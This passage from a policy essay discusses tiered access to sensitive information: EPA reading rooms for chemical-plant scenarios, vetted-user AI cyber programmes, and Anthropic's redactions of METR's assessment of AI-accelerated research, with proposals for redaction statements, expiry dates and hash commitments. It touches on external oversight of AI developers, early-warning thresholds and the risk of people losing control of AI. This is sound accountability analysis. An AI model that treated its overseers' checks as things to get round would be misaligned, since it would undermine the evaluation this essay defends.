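| Anyone online | The less sensitive parts of the plans, and a tool that shows whether an address might be in at least one plant's danger zone |
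| Anyone who visits a federal reading room | Scenarios for up to ten plants a month, on paper; visitors may take notes but not copies |
| People who live or work near a plant | Scenarios for local plants, if the local emergency committee chooses to offer them |
| Officials | Scenarios for official use |
| Qualified researchers | Scenarios, with the EPA's permission |

Unlike vetted readers, visitors to reading rooms don't have to explain why they want the information, but they must show photo identification and sign in. This deprives an attacker of anonymity, and the limit of ten plants a month slows them down. At that rate, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000 scenarios. Some critics warned that visitors could post their notes online. The agencies agreed, but thought that handwritten notes would take a long time to compile and that readers would trust them less than government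 documents.

Very few people have used the rooms. EPA's *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection* records 76 visits from 2016 to 2018, down from 227 in the previous period. From 2022 to 2024 there were 36, according to EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*. Across 55 rooms, that averages about one visit per room every four and a half years, though most visitors went to the room at the agency's headquarters in Washington. None of the state and local agencies that the EPA contacted had recorded any visits. The address tool was used more, with 349 enquiries in 2019 and 295 in 2020.

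The EPA expected an independent website with other information from the plans to make visits largely unnecessary. But in a proposed rule, EPA (2026) acknowledged that even large states have few reading rooms, generally far from the communities at risk. Only about a dozen people use the right to visit each year, so it puts little pressure on the 15,000 plants.

The effect on security is uncertain. The agency knows of no new data linking crime to the publication of sensitive information from the plans. A database of deliberate attacks on the process industries, which excludes transport and pipelines, contains no terrorist attack in North America since the 1970s. However, the government never put the full set of scenarios online, so this record cannot show whether secrecy protected the plants or terrorists were not interested in them.

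The scenarios have stayed in the reading rooms, but the EPA has repeatedly changed its mind about less sensitive information:

- In 2017 it required plants to give hazard information to anyone who asked, within 45 days.
- In 2019 it repealed the requirement, having decided that it had given security too little weight.
- In 2024 it restored the requirement for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant, a distance that covers 90% of the worst-case toxic releases. It also opened an online tool for everyone.
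- By April 2025 it had taken the tool down, as the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025) complained.
- In February 2026 it proposed to end the plants' duty to answer requests and to provide information through the online tool, without a map and with searches only by county or plant name.

One alternative in the 2026 proposal would take the tool offline permanently. In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (August 2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule by the end of the year. Each reversal came under a different president and with little new evidence about attacks. A law on AI disclosures could reduce this instability by requiring the responsible agency to record how people use each version and whether anyone misuses it.

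Reading rooms suit information that becomes dangerous when somebody can compare thousands of entries, but they would not work for the transcripts in the cyber example, because an attacker needs to read only one. The address tool is a better model for the six hospital flaws. A hospital could enter the name and version of its software and learn whether it needs an urgent update, without seeing how the flaw works. Hospitals should have to log in first, because an attacker could use a positive answer to learn which product to examine.

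### Programmes for vetted users in 2026

The largest tiered schemes in AI give approved people a more capable or less restricted model. One is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that advanced abilities should reach defenders broadly, but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The company planned to expand the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. These users could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer legitimate security requests than the ordinary version.

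OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still forbids approved members from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or carrying out destructive or unauthorised tests. The company also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

Anthropic initially ran two programmes. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program served vetted security professionals. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program and divided it into three tiers. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) invites security teams to apply for the tier that best suits their work. All three tiers include Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocking filters. Anthropic says it is still trying to reduce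 how often its public models wrongly block secure programming.

Anthropic also requires vetting for biology research, where deciding whom to admit is probably harder. A security team can often prove that it owns the system it wants to test, but a virologist can't as easily prove what she will do with an answer.

These programmes can produce independent evidence as well as better defences. A vetted team could rerun some of the 100 tasks in the cyber example and check whether 62 was a fair score. The public would benefit only if the programme's terms let the team publish its findings, including any the developer disliked.

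### Do more readers mean more leaks?

The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each reader independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the document each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 1% with ten evaluators and 86% with two thousand researchers. A developer should therefore write the researchers' version on the assumption that attackers will see it, as it would a warning to thousands of customers.

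The main reason to restrict the middle version rather than publish it is to gain time before attackers see it. If it leaks after six months, the developer may already have fixed the filter, and researchers will have had a head start on attackers. Many amateurs will also never see a document that circulates only in private. These advantages are temporary, so they justify a middle version only for information that will soon lose its value to attackers. Transcripts and thresholds are safer with a small group of evaluators.

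Leaks matter less in the programmes for vetted users, because a suspended user keeps no copy of the model. A user who shares her password can still do harm, but only until the developer notices the unusual activity.

### Who gets left out

In AI, as in biology, vetting tends to favour well-known institutions. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no registration papers or security certificates, and an analyst at a hospital in Kenya may have documents that a reviewer in San Francisco doesn't recognise. Solaiman warned that power is already concentrated in a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, while their systems affect people all over the world.

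Governments can make the exclusion explicit. In June 2026, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The original directive would have excluded the Kenyan analyst because of her nationality, however good her references were.

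Developers can reduce the bias by verifying individuals as well as organisations, as OpenAI does, and by accepting references from local professional bodies. They can also provide access through intermediaries. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that puts its cyber models into security companies' products and services. A small clinic that can afford such a service gets some of the protection without applying to OpenAI.

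Shevlane replies that open release would not necessarily spread power more evenly. Wide access to handcuffs mostly helps the police, who are allowed to use them, and AI surveillance tools would help employers more than employees. He also distinguishes between letting everyone use a technology and letting everyone influence the rules for its use. This is a good argument against assuming that openness produces equality, but it does little to help a defender whose attackers already have a capable model. The fairest rule for information about specific flaws is to give it to whoever runs the affected system, wherever they are.

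### Who chooses the critics?

A developer that decides who gets access can reject the researchers most likely to embarrass it and call the decision a security precaution. It can also reject them without being dishonest, because its staff will find it easier to trust people they know and like.

Wasil and colleagues propose review boards drawn from a laboratory's own safety and security teams. Those teams understand the danger, but they work for the company whose reputation is at stake. Shevlane suggests handing decisions to governments or independent bodies, or to a central platform that would host many developers' models and apply the same standards to all of them. The platform would treat critics more fairly, since its operators would have less reason to protect any one company from embarrassment. It would also become another attractive target for thieves.

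Putting a government in charge does not guarantee clear rules, and applicants cannot usefully appeal against criteria they have never seen. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By September, businesses were competing to join a "trusted partner" programme that offered early access, but people outside the administration were confused about the list of members, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

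The developer could write the security conditions for the researchers' version of the cyber report, and an outside body could decide who meets them. The developer could object to an applicant by giving evidence of a specific risk, but it would not have the final say.

### What governments might do with their version

OpenAI complied with the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, but said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". An administration that knows what each model can do and decides who may use it could reward friendly companies or punish those that criticize it. An intelligence agency might also want to keep flaws like those on the hospital list for its own use. The US National Security Agency did this with EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The exploit leaked, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt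 hospitals across England.

Shevlane notes that developers could use structured access to keep AI away from governments that want it for repression. That may work against a foreign government, but a company can rarely refuse its own government for long. Legal limits on officials are more realistic. Under the chemical rules, state and local officials must request the scenarios on official letterhead and certify that they will use them only for official purposes. A law on AI reports could go further by barring officials from using the information to choose contractors or plan attacks.

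The developer can also limit the damage by sending the six flaws to the software's makers on the same day it sends them to the government. The makers can then start on a patch immediately, and an agency that hoped to exploit the flaws in secret could do so only until hospitals installed the patch.

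## Checking what has been withheld

When a developer blacks out a passage, it knows whether the text would have helped an attacker, helped a competitor or embarrassed the company, but readers can't tell without relying on someone outside the company who has seen the original. In November 2026 METR published a report on Anthropic after reading a great deal of non-public material. The British Parliament then asked for the missing parts.

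### METR's redacted assessment

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's attempt to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Governments care about this because a company that uses its models to build better ones may advance faster than laws and safeguards can. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

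Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. METR disclosed this and listed the missing evidence by type, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe even in general terms without revealing what they hid.

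The main evidence that remained public was a score combining many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, but other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can dispute that calculation, but they cannot see some of the evidence METR used to choose among explanations for the faster rise.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put AI's share of the speed-up below 50%, using a simple model of research:

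**progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45**

Labour here includes work done by AI, and computing means what researchers use to test their ideas. If a company doubles both, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would multiply it by only about 1.46. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing, so some of the progress is due to the computing. Anthropic's figures on algorithmic progress and bottlenecks might help to settle the disagreement with METR, but they are redacted.

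### One estimate in two wordings

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with access to the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) gave investors much the same message.

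In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" described it more informatively than "less than two".

The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was, and most readers of "not yet" would probably imagine a wider margin. The margin mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold, although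 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Trade secrecy is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision in August to leave out the sentence about exceeding two, because a competitor could hardly build anything with it. Anthropic presumably agreed by November, when it could have redacted METR's review but let the comparison appear. It may have left the sentence out to keep an uncertain figure out of a public summary or to avoid the headlines, but only the people who edited the report know which.

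### The British committee's letters

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the complete METR report in a letter of 27 November. He gave the company until 4 December to send it or justify each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

On the day of the deadline, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to share the full report or the missing material. White wrote that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The same two-sentence explanation covered every redaction.

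Byrne (2026) replied within hours. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by Friday 11 December.

A Commons committee can formally order people in Britain to hand over documents, but it cannot easily enforce an order against a company whose records and senior executives are in California. Anthropic also has some reason to worry about confidentiality, because in December 2018 another Commons committee published internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. Anthropic could ask for a firm promise of confidentiality before it sends anything, or let members read the report at its London office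 without taking copies, much as the EPA does with its worst-case scenarios for chemical plants.

### Does slowing rivals count as security?

Anthropic has not claimed that the redacted evidence would help anyone commit a crime or build a weapon. Its first stated reason for the redactions is commercial. Its second, that the evidence could speed up other developers, might be commercial or about safety.

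The safety argument is serious. If AI is advancing too fast for people to control, a published account of how one company doubled its pace would make the problem worse, and its readers would include developers or states with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and in early December he proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. It would be odd for a company with those views to publish such an account.

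Redacting passages slows everyone's research except Anthropic's. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would redact the same passages and could give the same explanation. Anthropic might answer that a careful developer should stay ahead of careless ones, but readers would then have to trust its judgement of who is careful. Its explanation would be more convincing if it accepted some disadvantage itself, for example by slowing its own research or by showing the evidence to officials who could slow all developers' research.

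The risk of disclosure also depends on who reads the report. A parliamentary committee trains no models, so it cannot use the evidence to develop them faster. The only danger in giving it a copy is a leak, and the company and the committee can reduce that danger by agreeing on how members will read the report. Anthropic's reason for redacting the public version therefore does not by itself justify refusing Byrne.

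It also suits some kinds of evidence better than others. Because the contents are secret, the following table is only a tentative guide to how useful each type might be.

| Redacted evidence | What a rival might gain | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Confirmation that a certain pace is possible | A check on METR's factor of two |
| Details of bottlenecks | Which problems to work on, and which to leave alone | A way to judge whether the acceleration will continue |
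| Forecasts | A target to aim for | Early warning |
| Intermediate measures | Possibly some hints about training methods | A check on how METR reasoned from data to conclusion |

A rival would learn little from a bare estimate of progress beyond what METR has already concluded publicly, but an explanation of which bottlenecks Anthropic has overcome, and how, could save the rival months. Anthropic may have good reasons for treating both the same way, but White's letter gives none.

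### Evidence or verdicts

Six weeks before METR published, one of its researchers, writing in a personal capacity, argued that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their conclusions (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" AI companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. She says the field first needs far more evidence, which outsiders should be able to read so they can "form their own views". Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to rely on their judgment on every hard scientific question.

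Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies would learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which they rarely manage in private because talking to competitors is socially and legally awkward. Scientists outside the companies, who stand to gain much less from speed, could help set standards. And the public could tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

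She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. For instance, when METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, it published a description of its methods but withheld its prompts and code. She still thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the incident about as well as she could. Readers of the November report on Anthropic are much worse off, as METR said.

Her argument about companies learning from each other works well for safety methods. If one company finds a better way to monitor its AI agents, everyone gains when the others copy it. Evidence about acceleration is different, because competitors may learn from it how to accelerate. Her other two arguments still apply. An economist could use the redacted estimates to test METR's reasoning without helping anyone train a model, and nobody can judge whether METR did its work well without seeing those estimates.

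Anthropic prefers to rely on evaluators with deep access, who can read the dangerous and commercially sensitive material it does not publish and then publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. The aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. METR, SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture are evaluating Anthropic.

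This approach can give a critic far more information than any publication would. METR received scores for models the public had never heard of and talked to the researchers who could explain those scores. But the public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, and the company still controls the evidence that would show whether the evaluator deserves that trust. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended the redactions on the same grounds as White.

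### Redaction statements

The easiest check is for the evaluator to state what is missing and whether it matters. METR's statements have varied a good deal. After METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in a forum comment: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

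Those earlier statements make the November one more informative because they show that METR doesn't routinely complain about redactions. Byrne might never have written his letter if METR had lacked the right to reveal how much was redacted.

Readers cannot tell from a redaction statement whether the redactions were justified. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. An evaluator could also give its own opinion of each type of redaction, such as "a competitor could use this" or "we see no reason to withhold this". That would put some pressure on the company without revealing the contents, but it would also strain the evaluator's relationship with the company. METR has noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

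The statements also do not cover evidence that was never included in a report. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact, but it disclosed the change anyway. Anthropic's February risk report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but saying only that "nothing was redacted" would have been rather misleading, because the company relied heavily on internal evidence that it only summarised. METR said that it had not reviewed whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate.

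### A second reader

An evaluator who reads the full text can find ordinary mistakes as well as bad redactions. METR (2026) received extra material for its review of that February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that even without this error the survey was too small and too crudely worded to support much of a conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and said the evidence in the report was inadequate.

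Readers learned from this review that Anthropic's conclusion was reasonable but its argument was weak. With only the company's summary of the survey, they could not have known this and would have had no reason to doubt the "no".

A second reader who sees both the full and redacted versions can also judge whether individual redactions change the meaning. METR (2026) could do this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because it had access to the five redacted passages. This works best when there are few passages and the reader has time to consider each one.

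METR, the second reader, is itself hard to check. It sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. These precautions make sense because attackers have already targeted METR twice, but they prevent most of its staff from reviewing their colleagues' most sensitive work. The members of the November team did not all agree on the main conclusion, and the public cannot see the evidence they disagreed about.

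A company could appoint two people to review the withheld material separately and publish separate opinions. Agreement between them would be more convincing than either opinion alone, provided they did not have the same friends and funders. However, a second reviewer would mean that more people had access to the material and might leak it.

### Regulators, courts and legislatures

Evaluators read what a company agrees to show them. Public bodies can sometimes demand to see more, but the laws described earlier differ greatly in whether any official sees the unredacted text. METR's report falls outside most of those laws because Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily.

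American courts have a well-tested method for disputes over government secrets. When somebody sues for a document under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency usually must list everything it has withheld, with the legal ground for each item. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case. The agency must also release any part of the document it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. If the list doesn't settle the dispute, the judge can read the disputed passages in private.

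Byrne demanded a reason for every redaction, which was close to asking for such an index. Anthropic could have answered without revealing any secrets by marking each redacted passage as a training method, an estimate, a forecast or a quotation from staff. It would then have had to explain why each kind needed protection, and readers could have noticed the weaker explanations more easily.

Courts have a limited ability to judge AI research. Few judges could tell whether a bottleneck was a valuable secret or common knowledge, so they would probably defer to the company's experts, as they often defer to intelligence agencies. A judge can appoint an independent expert, but most experts on this subject work for Anthropic's competitors or have worked for Anthropic. Litigation is also slow, and a ruling two years from now would concern models that are no longer in use.

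The United States Congress has more power over Anthropic than Byrne's committee does. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full report and for whatever else its leaders know. He regretted the redactions but thought an investigation with them was better than none. Such subpoenas could discourage voluntary access like the access Anthropic gave METR. If evaluators' confidential reports routinely ended up before hostile politicians, other companies might decline to invite evaluators. A law requiring access would prevent companies from refusing.

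### Expiry dates

Commercial secrets in AI lose their value quickly, so a developer could give each redaction a date on which the passage becomes public unless someone renews the secrecy. Similarly, an order that President Obama signed in 2009 required officials who classified a government document to choose a date or event for releasing it, with a default of ten years if they could not settle on an earlier one.

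Ten years would be far too long to withhold redacted material about AI models. Suppose rivals would work out one of Anthropic's redacted methods in nine months. The company would lose almost nothing by publishing it then, and critics could check METR's reasoning. If research across the industry is getting faster, the delay should get shorter too.

A company should have to give a fresh reason to someone outside it each time it renews a redaction. Otherwise renewal would become automatic. Under this rule, a few passages might rightly stay secret for years, such as one describing a way past a biology filter that nobody has managed to fix.

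Redactions that expire do so too late to help with urgent decisions. A government that wants to know in December whether AI is accelerating AI research cannot wait until the following August for the evidence. But a company that knows its hidden passages will become public has a reason to describe them honestly now. Anthropic would probably have worded its August summary differently if it had expected readers to see the private version by Christmas.

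### How a hash commits a developer to a hidden document

All of these checks assume that the developer keeps the original text and doesn't quietly change it. A cryptographic hash can guard against such changes. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different string. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the file.

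Anthropic already uses hashes for the undisclosed software flaws in its public ledger. A developer that wanted to commit itself to a description of a flaw would proceed roughly like this:

1. It writes the description and adds a long random number at the end.
2. It runs the whole file through the hash function.
3. It publishes the hash, with the date, and keeps the file secret.
4. It tells the software's maintainers privately and waits for a fix.
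5. It publishes the file, including the random number.
6. Anyone can now run the file through the same function. If the result matches the published hash, the developer had exactly this text on the earlier date.

Adding a secret random number to a file before hashing it prevents others from guessing the contents. If a company publishes the hash of a sentence in which the only secret is a figure known to lie between 1.00 and 3.00, there are 201 possibilities to two decimal places. A rival could hash them all in well under a second and see which one matches. If the sentence is hashed together with a random 128-bit number, the rival has to try up to 2^128 numbers, or about 3.4 × 10^38, for each possible figure.

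It would be about as hard for the developer to cheat by swapping in a different document later, because that document would need the same hash as the original. Even if the developer prepared both documents in advance, it would need about 2^128 attempts to find a matching pair by trial and error. At a trillion attempts a second, that would take roughly ten billion billion years.

METR could have published a hash of its unredacted report in November. If Byrne's committee ever received a confidential copy, a clerk could then check in seconds that it matched the text METR had written. METR could also confirm this by telephone, but the hash would still work in five years, when the staff who wrote the report may have left. For the same reason, hashes would suit California's rule that companies keep unredacted documents for five years. At present, nobody outside the company could tell if the stored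 copy had changed.

A developer can also hash each paragraph separately, with its own random number, and publish the list of hashes. It could then show a regulator paragraph 12 and prove that the paragraph was in the original document, while keeping paragraph 13 secret. The public could check the visible paragraphs in the same way.

### What a hash cannot prove

A hash can show whether a document has been changed, but not whether its contents were true. If Anthropic had hashed its February risk report before METR saw it, the hash would not have revealed that a survey answer was miscounted. A hash also can't show whether a redaction was honest or made to hide something embarrassing.

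Until the developer reveals the file, readers can't tell from its hash whether it describes a serious flaw, a trivial one or no flaw at all. Anthropic has marked few of the findings in its ledger as fixed, so readers have to take most of the others on trust. An auditor could reduce this doubt by confidentially checking the files for a random sample of entries. If 5% of the entries were worthless, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

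A developer could also hash one forecast that its next model will be dangerous and another that it will be safe, wait for the results, and reveal only the forecast that turned out to be right. To prevent this, the developer can publish a label with each hash, such as "risk forecast for the next model, only version", and have a second reader confirm that the label is accurate. An archive or a newspaper should also hold a copy of the list, because if the only copy is on the developer's own website, the developer can replace an entry and keep the original date.

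More advanced cryptography can prove some facts about a sealed document. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could show that the hidden figure in its report was below two without revealing it. But the proof would cover only the number somebody typed into the file. To find out whether research had accelerated by that amount, an outsider would still have to examine the company's records and talk to its staff.

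A hash also cannot force anyone to disclose a file. If Anthropic refuses Byrne again on 11 December, a published hash would not help the committee obtain the text. It would only let people detect an altered copy if a court or a later law forced Anthropic to release the report.
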